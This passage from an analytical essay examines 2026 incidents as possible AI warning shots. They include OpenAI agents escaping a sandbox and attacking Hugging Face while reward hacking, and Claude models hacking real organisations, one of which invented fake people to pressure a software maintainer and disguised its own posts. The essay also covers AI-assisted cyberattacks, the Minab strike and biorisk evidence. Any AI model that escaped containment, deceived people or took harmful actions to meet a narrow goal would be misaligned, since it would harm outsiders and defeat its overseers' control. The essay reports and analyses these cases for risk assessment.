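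One weakness of the investigation is that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. There were over a thousand transcripts, many of them enormously long, so the researchers could not read them all themselves. They found that the model often adopted the agents' point of view, and they warn that the examples it chose may make the agents look better intentioned or better organised than they were. The totals for agents and messages are probably more reliable than these examples.

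The agents left a real sandbox, but OpenAI's account of the attack includes no case of a model copying its own weights. They controlled computers outside OpenAI while still running on OpenAI's hardware, and the attack faded once most of them had stopped. But on 19 July, agents based on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the package server.

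### The cases disclosed afterwards

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, across three incidents, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but Irregular, the outside company that hosted the tests, had left the internet connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

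The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. It had noted beforehand that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.
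- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

The Mythos 5 run also shows how far a model could get without resources of its own. The model needed an email address to publish the package, and it seemed to need a phone number to get one. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number, and all of them failed. Then it found an email provider that didn't require a phone number, so it no longer needed the money. A model trying to survive independently would need much more money than a phone number costs.

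The UK case is harder to blame on a faulty sandbox, because staff at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst sequence, it tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it, and edited its earlier posts to look harmless when someone objected. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI noticed only because its security team spotted unusual data leaving one of its systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began.

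Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are about one in 23,500, while AISI's figure is about one in 12. The rates are not comparable, because AISI's agents had free use of the internet and most of Anthropic's tests had no internet connection. But the gap suggests that Anthropic's rate is low in large part because of a lack of opportunity.

In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test that Irregular was running. Irregular blamed the same fault in its test environment that Anthropic had described and denied that any "sandbox escape" had occurred, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison, who keeps a running list of such cases, records that Google confirmed three more on 18 September. According to Willison (2026), Google had known about them since July but had seen no need to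 announce them, because its Gemini model had done no harm and had stopped each time it determined that a target was real.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that OpenAI agents had also taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Australia's government learned on 10 September that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to files on a public health statistics portal in June. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Nobody outside OpenAI could have treated these incidents as warning shots in June, before the agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

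### Rogue behaviour, reward hacking or failed security

Many news reports described the OpenAI agents as having gone rogue. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected the day after OpenAI's announcement. Common Dreams reported her argument that people who use terms like "rogue" and "loss of human control" confuse a faulty reward function with autonomy. In her view, the system was working on a task that people had assigned to it and given it the access to carry out.

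She is right that nobody has found agents pursuing goals of their own. They were trying to pass a test. Her account of the task fits less well with what investigators later learned. The instructions limited each agent to one specified vulnerability, and nobody had given the agents access to Hugging Face. Reward hacking is also a kind of misalignment, so calling the incident reward hacking doesn't mean it wasn't misalignment.

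Some experimental evidence bears on whether this kind of escape is minor. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained on 80 real training environments in which it could cheat. They then tested it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face and UK incidents, with another language model faking the result of every action. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies. It also gave advice on building bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. Simulations can exaggerate bad behavior, and a model may act differently if it suspects that nothing is real. Still, the comparison suggests that rewarding a model for small cheats can make it willing to do serious harm for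 a high score.

Others see mainly a security failure. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, published in Lawfare, the law professor Klonick (2026) argues that OpenAI described its own negligence in a way that advertised how powerful its models were. She writes that OpenAI's agents got out because "someone left the door open", and she quotes the security specialist Dan Guido, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

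The timeline supports much of this, since OpenAI ran the tests with safeguards switched off and restarted them two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. But the open door better describes the Anthropic and Meta cases, where someone had left the internet connected. OpenAI's agents got out through previously unknown flaws, after security staff had closed an earlier route. Klonick wrote on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports.

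A security failure also explains only how the agents got out, not why they tried or why so many kept going after noting that the attack was out of bounds. The UK case is the best evidence on their motives, because internet access was part of the design and a model still tried to deceive a stranger. But the evidence is mixed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe there was no legitimate solution, and AISI can't tell when the agent understood that the people were real. In other runs, agents did the same even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

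Anthropic changed its interpretation of its three incidents within weeks. In July it judged them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. By 31 August it described them as a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems, which it called motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

The three explanations are mostly compatible. Flawed training and impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat, and weak containment let the cheating reach other people's computers. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls the result "genie behavior", which is a better term than "rogue". A genie in a folk tale grants a wish in a way the wisher would never have accepted.

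### Can sceptics still dismiss it?

Premise 2 holds up well for the staged tests. The files in Apollo's test were dummies, the Fudan models were following instructions, and so was Mythos Preview when it broke out. People therefore had a fair reason to dismiss those results.

Premise 2 is only partly right about the Hugging Face incident. People accepted that AI was the cause even though nobody died. Hugging Face reported an AI attacker on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted five days later that the agents were its own. Khlaaf and Klonick don't dispute this, but they reject the idea that the incident reveals a danger of machines escaping human control, so it meets only half of the definition of a clear case. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called the same incident "a quintessential warning shot".

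The sceptics in Tetlock's study were waiting for an AI that could replicate and avoid shutdown. They would have some reason to remain sceptical, because the OpenAI agents did not replicate and some volunteered to be shut down.

Klonick rejects the frightening interpretation, but she does not conclude that developers will fix the fault by themselves. She wants mandatory incident reporting, independent audits of how companies contain their models, and liability for harm to outsiders. As she points out, people can support all of these without believing that the models are about to go rogue. Her position is a counterexample to the assumption in Premise 2 that someone who sees a mere fault will leave it to the company. Members of Congress also proposed a bill the day after OpenAI's announcement, without waiting for agreement on what the events meant.

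OpenAI's response is harder to classify because it called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, yet seems to have treated it as a fault to fix. It shut down the research model and restricted access to its weights. It also set out a long list of repairs, including stronger sandboxes and closer monitoring, while preparing to release its next model, Astra.

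## Cyberattacks and military strikes whose cause is disputed

Investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face incident because the agents left tens of thousands of messages and didn't hide their reasoning. Criminals and spies who use AI have good reason to hide that they used it, and armed forces keep their records secret. In these cases people can usually agree on the damage but not on how much of it AI caused.

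### Two break-ins with a record of the AI's work

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had stopped a spying campaign run through Claude Code, its programming agent. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how Anthropic's threat intelligence team found the campaign. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Claude into believing it was doing defensive tests for a security company. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into some of them.

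Anthropic could estimate Claude's share of the work because the attackers were using its service. This is among the most direct kinds of evidence, but outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's own account of it.

The second break-in did more damage. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to get into nine Mexican government agencies. These included the tax and elections authorities, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence, and took administrative control of the infrastructure behind Jalisco state's IT systems.

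SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reports that Claude Code accounted for about 75% of the remote commands sent to government computers. The figure comes from Gambit Security, an Israeli startup. Gambit found the attacker's conversations with Claude exposed online while testing new ways to watch hackers, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). The attacker had claimed to be looking for flaws for a reward. Claude warned of malicious intent at first but eventually complied, according to a report quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*.

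Gambit announced $61 million in funding on the day it published, so it had a reason to want attention. But Anthropic investigated the claims and banned the accounts involved, so Gambit probably didn't invent the story. The 75% figure is less informative than it looks, because one human instruction can lead to hundreds of commands. Accounts differ on how many people were involved. SC Media describes a single hacker, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group.

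In May 2026 the industrial security firm Dragos reported that Claude had also done most of the technical work in a break-in at Mexico's third-largest municipal water utility. The attackers had shown no earlier interest in the utility's physical equipment, but Claude found the control systems without being asked, identified them as a valuable target and worked out a possible route to them. The attackers never got control of the equipment. This was misuse, but the AI made the attack more dangerous than the attackers had planned.

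### The attack on Minnesota's water systems

On 26 and 27 July 2026, hackers attacked the controls of municipal water systems across Minnesota. IBTimes UK's *Iran-Linked Hackers Hit 36 Minnesota Water Systems* reports that staff in Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, took roughly 90 minutes to regain manual control of the water plant. Another town, Maple Plain, declared a local emergency. The state found no contaminated drinking water. FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota* notes that "impacted" systems were those with signs of malicious activity, whether or not anyone lost service.

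The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency warned on 30 July that utilities in at least seven states had reported attacks that week. The Hacker News (2026) lists flooding and loss of water pressure among the effects.

Nobody has published evidence that AI played any part in the Minnesota cyberattacks. The closest is an outside expert's remark in FOX 9's *MN water system cyberattacks* that attackers now use AI to find weaknesses, but he was speaking generally. The hackers may not have needed AI, because the controllers at many of these sites had a known flaw with no patch. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA had warned in April that hackers linked to Iran were targeting these controllers.

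Officials were not sure who the human attackers were either. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) reports that intelligence agencies thought Iran was likely responsible. The federal government had still not confirmed this in early August, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026).

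### The British and American warnings

By the end of 2026, officials were warning of AI-assisted attacks as a general trend. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen such attacks increase since September. Attackers were using software that security professionals had built to test their own defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The harm consisted of break-ins and disrupted operations, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and gained no new capability from the tools.

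The FBI issued its own warning on 5 December. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the campaigns had been running since at least October and had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors. The FBI named no victims or culprits. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*, citing the New York Times, lists intrusions that may have been part of these campaigns, into an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database of warrants and background checks, and the Agriculture Department. Officials suspected hackers linked to China, which denies it.

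The FBI identified AI's role from technical traces. It published 102 internet addresses and the characteristic marks left by Artex, a free attack framework, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike Anthropic's evidence, these traces don't depend on an AI company's cooperation, which matters when attackers run a downloaded model on their own machines. But they reveal little about how the work was divided between humans and AI. *FBI Warns AI Agents Are Automating Attacks on US Government* (Faisal, 2026) describes agents that rework failed requests and exploit newly found credentials by themselves, while *FBI warns attackers use autonomous AI against infrastructure and government* (Monitum OT, 2026) stresses that humans direct the tools.

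### Why no attack became a moment of alarm

Two older cases, neither involving AI agents, help explain which cyberattacks people notice. In 2021, attackers locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies petrol and jet fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company suspended operations, although the attackers never touched the pipeline's controls and caused no physical damage. Drivers queued and panic-bought fuel, prices rose and the White House got involved. Colonial paid a ransom of $4.4 million.

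The attacks on Ukraine's power grid were technically much more serious. In 2015, hackers broke into three electricity distributors and cut off about 230,000 people for a few hours. In 2016, they briefly took a substation near Kyiv offline, though they had meant to do longer-lasting damage. Neither attack made much lasting impression outside the security profession. Part of the reason is surely that Americans pay more attention to problems at their own petrol stations than to power cuts in Ukraine. But the difference also suggests that people judge a cyberattack by how much it disrupts their daily lives.

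By that standard, the spying campaign and the Mexican breach were bound to make little impression, because people whose tax records have been stolen can still go about their day. The attack on a Minnesota town's water plant came closer to meeting it, and would have been a more memorable warning if the town's water tower had not been full. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) credits the tower with preventing worse harm.

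AI's role in cyberattacks has grown gradually, which makes it even harder for one attack to stand out, because people compare each attack with the one before it. In the spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, Claude did most of the work under human direction. On 1 July 2026 the security company Sysdig described what it believed was the first ransomware attacker automated from end to end, and by the autumn the NCSC was reporting such tools as a trend. These steps added up to a large change over the year, though none was large by itself. Serious attacks are also frequent, so a single one is easier to overlook. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that the NCSC counted 80 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2026, or about one every four or five days.

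NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years. Someone who believes this forecast will learn little when such an attack happens. They should act when they accept the forecast, because they may never act if they wait to be surprised.

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* offers a different explanation: most people never heard about the earlier attacks. The report on the automated ransomware reached only a few specialist outlets, and the details of the Mexican breach came from little-known security firms. The Hugging Face incident got more attention partly because a leading AI company told people it mattered. This probably explains the public's reaction better than habituation does, since people can't get used to attacks they haven't heard of. It explains less about security officials, who did know about the attacks, and it doesn't fit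 the 2025 spying campaign, which made front pages but no longer seemed urgent a month later.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. It reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, though other counts differ slightly.

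The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017 walls separated the school from the compound, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

Before the war, the site entered the Maven Smart System still labelled as military. Maven, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data to help commanders choose and manage targets. The school was one of the targets it recommended for the first day. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and some staff expected it to flag outdated intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the military's civilian protection teams by roughly 90%, and nobody from those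 teams reviewed the site.

On this account, the error was a wrong label in a human-made database. AI did not create it but helped it get through quickly. Some people also seem to have checked less because they thought the software was checking, which is operator error. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that no reporting establishes that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school.

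The companies and officials involved have mostly placed responsibility elsewhere:

- Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a feature that re-examines intelligence and flags inconsistencies.
- Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven and helped rank targets, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, as The Next Web (June 2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*.
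- Former military officials blamed "humans — not AI" and pointed to stale data. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final call, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
- President Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

Even if a human made the final decision, AI could have greatly influenced it. An officer with minutes to review a target that software has recommended has much less chance to check it than one with hours and a team of analysts.

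The Pentagon has not published its findings, although officials say the investigation has been nearly complete for months. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Hegseth's advisers were holding the report back until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. It was still unreleased on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

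O'Connor compares Minab with the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner and killing 290 people in 1988, when there was no AI to blame. Armed forces make such mistakes without AI, so a sceptic can fairly call Minab weak evidence that AI makes them more likely. The incident in which American troops nearly boarded a ship is better evidence, although nobody died. According to Wattan News Agency's Arabic summary of O'Connor's article, AI-generated intelligence had wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

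### Testing one breach and one strike against the criteria

The Mexican breach and the Minab strike do well on different criteria for an effective warning. The table leaves out whether a policy response was available.

| Criterion | Mexican breach | Minab strike |
|---|---|---|
| Likely and timely | Yes, it happened while governments could still act | Yes, for the same reason |
| Visceral | Barely, since the attackers took records | Yes, more than 100 children died |
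| Sudden | No, it lasted over two months and came to light afterwards | Yes |
| Unexpected | Partly, because Anthropic had disclosed a similar campaign | Partly, because armed forces made such errors before AI |
| Attribution | Good, with the conversations as evidence | Disputed, with the main report unpublished |
| Backlash against AI | Very little | Some questions about AI, but most criticism of the US government |

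More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target, but the harshest official judgement concerned the United States. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. That judgement is about people's duty to verify a target, which applies whether or not they use AI.

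An enemy state is the easiest target for blame after a cyberattack. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, asks whether the water attacks were part of the war with Iran, and American officials suspect China of the later intrusions. Even if investigators proved that AI had helped in Minnesota, people would probably still direct most of their anger at Iran. When there is no obvious state to blame, as in Mexico, blame naturally falls on the attacker, and the AI developer can respond by banning an account.

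People often propose solutions that involve more automation. The FBI wants organisations to contain attacks automatically, and Palantir responded to Minab by adding a feature to Maven. After the 2025 campaign, Anthropic argued that the abilities that help attackers also make Claude crucial for defence. These measures may all be sensible, but none would slow the development of more capable AI.

### What this does to premise 4

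Premise 4 is that the remaining candidates for warning shots are mass-casualty events, which are infrequent and hard to trace to AI. The cyber cases suggest that tracing is easier than this premise implies. Investigators found AI's role from a developer's records, from an attacker's exposed conversations and from signs of a known tool. None of these methods is reliable, and a careful attacker could defeat the first two by running an open model privately. But they still give investigators far more evidence than a biological virus would.

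The Minab strike supports the premise better, because many people died and AI's role is disputed. But part of the difficulty in determining that role is political. The Pentagon has the records, and publishing its report could settle much of the uncertainty about what Maven did and what staff expected of it. The report might also show that AI mattered less than many people assume.

So far no event has combined many deaths with a well-documented AI cause. A cyberattack could, for example if an AI agent shut down a city's water or a hospital's equipment and left traces like those the FBI published. Premise 4 understates that possibility. Even then, people might accept that AI had carried out the attack but conclude that the danger was Iran or China, not the AI.

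## An AI-enabled biological attack

A virus copies itself, so a person who released one could kill far more people than they could reach directly. The damage from a cyberattack usually stops growing once staff regain control of their machines, but an outbreak can keep growing after police have arrested the attacker. This is the main reason an engineered disease is the usual example of a mass-casualty warning shot. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) illustrates criminal misuse of AI with a disease that kills most of the world's population.

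A biological attack could be severe enough to be the catastrophe itself, so the candidates for a warning shot are smaller. One is a foiled plot, in which police or an AI company stop someone before anybody falls ill. Another is a small attack that kills perhaps a handful of people, or a few hundred, and then ends. The third is a pandemic, which could kill hundreds of thousands of people or more. In all three, a person would be misusing AI. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself.

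Specialists most often mention a small chemical attack as the precedent. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that several people working on biological risk fear AI could make such attacks easier for similar groups. Aum had also tried biological weapons, but those attempts failed so completely that the authorities learned of them only after arresting cult members for the gas attack.

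Successful biological attacks are very rare. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the people who want to commit one seldom have the expertise and resources. The worry is that AI could supply the expertise. Boko Haram militants have already used several chatbots, including to design explosives, according to University of Cambridge research cited by The Irish Times.

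### What AI did for novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on uplift comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants worked alone on tasks that model the steps of building a virus, using a harmless one. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off.

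Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A null result was therefore about 64% likely if AI had doubled the odds and about 95% likely if it had made no difference, so it favours "no difference" over "doubled" by a factor of only about 1.5. It is stronger evidence against larger effects, with a factor of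 about 3.5 against a tripling of the odds.

Other studies find much more uplift on tasks that require no laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites one in which novices using AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 model had beaten 94% of virology experts at troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A model can do very well on a biology test and still be little help to a beginner in the laboratory.

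### Does the result still hold for late-2026 models?

If the novices failed because they lacked hands-on skill, a more knowledgeable chatbot might not help them much. Some evidence supports this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the AI.

But the models also gave bad advice. An analysis of the participants' conversations by the non-profit SecureBio and the think tank RAND found that the AI was frequently wrong, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. One of the trial's authors said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Better models would make fewer of these mistakes, so this reason for the null result is probably weaker now.

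Novices also did not make full use of the models' abilities. Hindustan Times reports that on a virology troubleshooting test, experts averaged 22%, novices using AI scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. The comparison is rough because the novices may have used older models. Still, it suggests that someone who let an AI agent do more of the planning could have done better than someone who asked it questions and judged the answers themselves.

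A real attacker might not be a novice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology could gain more from AI than beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. But the trial gave its participants a laboratory and all their materials, while an attacker would have to obtain these without attracting attention.

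Anthropic thinks its models have become dangerous enough to need special precautions. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it acknowledged some uncertainty. It had called the CB-2 judgement for the earlier Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

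These judgements concern later models, so they don't contradict the trial, but they don't replace it either. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists the tests behind the September judgement as expert probing, automated evaluations and a tabletop exercise that paired biologists with AI specialists. None of these shows whether a beginner could carry out the work in a laboratory.

A newer human trial has the same gap. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection compared its own model with a Chinese rival, Kimi K3, by asking novices to write a plan for reconstructing a virus. The report concluded that neither model offered material uplift, but the trial had few participants, one extreme outlier and no laboratory work. The 2025 result is therefore fairly good evidence that AI was not enabling beginners to make viruses in 2025, but weak evidence about late 2026. The 2025 trial's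 paper also warns against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

### What Anthropic blocked

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. The users were working scientists who had bypassed Anthropic's ban on access from their countries, and several were on state-backed projects. Anthropic did not name them or claim that they meant harm.

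In one case, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making a virus more transmissible. The civilian applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days and later modified the platform to send biology questions to models that refused less often.

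Claude helped some researchers much more than others. One exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks, but the filters limited the work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help mostly clerical. Another used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour.

Outside experts reacted more strongly than Anthropic did. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI, according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Weber's description goes further than the evidence, because Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Volz that the company didn't know whether the research "was meant to be weaponised". Most of the 35 or so research efforts Anthropic found in a 30-day sweep of users linked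 to adversarial states were ordinary civilian science.

These cases are the closest so far to a foiled plot, but it is not very clear what the scientists intended. Nobody disputes that they used AI, because Anthropic had records. But the same experiment can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and an AI company that blocks an account sees only the user's questions. To show what the work was for, someone would probably have to find the people, their materials and their plans.

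### What forecasters expect

Forecasters think a large attack is unlikely in any one year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

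If those answers were consistent, the forecast should then have jumped to 1.5%, but it didn't. Later in 2025, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters about a similar event in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* and got a median of 0.3% again. Different people answered a slightly different question, which may explain some of the gap. People may also expect a milestone to be more momentous than it turns out to be.

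The 77 forecasters also predicted the results of the laboratory trial, and they expected 27% of the AI group to succeed. After they learned the true figure, the median forecast for an outbreak fell to 0.2%. They said it would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Over five years, an annual risk of 0.2% adds up to about 1%, and one of 1.5% to about 7%.

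In both surveys, "human-caused" includes laboratory accidents and attacks without AI, so neither measures the risk of AI-enabled attacks specifically. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* isolates AI's contribution better. It estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a fairly complex virus. That would mean about 10,000 expected deaths a year.

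Some people close to the industry are far more worried about the near term. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times that he and his colleagues were anticipating trouble within a year, potentially including "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident". The surveyed forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory and underestimated how soon it would match virologists on a test. Their forecasts suggest that a large attack in a given year is improbable, but it is unclear whether the probability is 0.2% or several times that.

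### Was the outbreak deliberate?

No one can blame AI for an attack until they know there was one, and three earlier cases show how long that can take.

In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. While the first victim was in hospital, the US health secretary implied that he might have fallen ill from drinking from a stream. Within weeks investigators had the letters, which showed that the outbreak was deliberate, but finding the sender took nearly seven years. The FBI spent much of that time investigating the wrong scientist. By 2008 it had settled on Bruce Ivins, who worked at the Army's biodefence laboratory and killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific review in 2011 found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come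 from.

In 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. In 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible, and visiting researchers found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Although this was an accident and not an attack, its cause took 13 years to settle because the government that knew the answer controlled the site and the medical records.

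The origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved. In 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group thought the evidence favoured a spillover from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak, partly because China had not shared data on early patients or on its laboratories' work. American intelligence agencies have reached conflicting conclusions, most of them with low confidence. This dispute is mainly about whether the outbreak was natural or accidental, and an investigation that also had to consider an attack would be harder.

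The 2001 anthrax attacks were easy to recognise as deliberate because the anthrax was sent in letters. If the only evidence is sick people, investigators have to infer intent from the disease and the pattern of cases, which may be very hard when the disease already circulates naturally. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American advisory body, thinks attribution has improved since 2001 but is still not fully ready for the next attack. The commission also warns that AI could help people design agents that evade current attribution methods, though AI could also help investigators.

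### Did AI make a difference?

After establishing that an attack took place, investigators would still need to show that AI gave the attacker real uplift. The best evidence would normally be the attacker's conversations with a chatbot, which could show what the attacker asked, when, and whether an answer got them past a problem. The provider might also have payment details and an account name.

Even with a complete record, people could dispute how much the AI helped. A prosecutor could point to hundreds of answers about virology. The company could reply that the same information is in textbooks, and that novices with only the internet did just as well in the 2025 trial. The record would be most convincing if it showed that the attacker failed repeatedly without AI, then succeeded soon after following the AI's advice.

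Statistics could support the case that AI enabled an attack, but wouldn't settle it. If AI had raised the annual risk of a lone attacker causing an epidemic from 0.1% to 0.6%, about five in six such epidemics would not have happened without it. It would then be reasonable to bet that AI had enabled a particular epidemic, but a sceptic could reject the model that produced the risk estimates.

There would often be no complete record. The retention periods below come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, OpenAI's developer documentation and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

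| Record | How long the AI company keeps it |
|---|---|
| Claude chat that a user deletes | Up to 30 days |
| Claude chat that a safety filter flags | Up to 2 years |
| Safety score for a flagged Claude chat | Up to 7 years |
| OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs for developers' use of its models | Up to 30 days by default |
| Prompts and answers of OpenAI's zero-retention customers | Not kept after processing |

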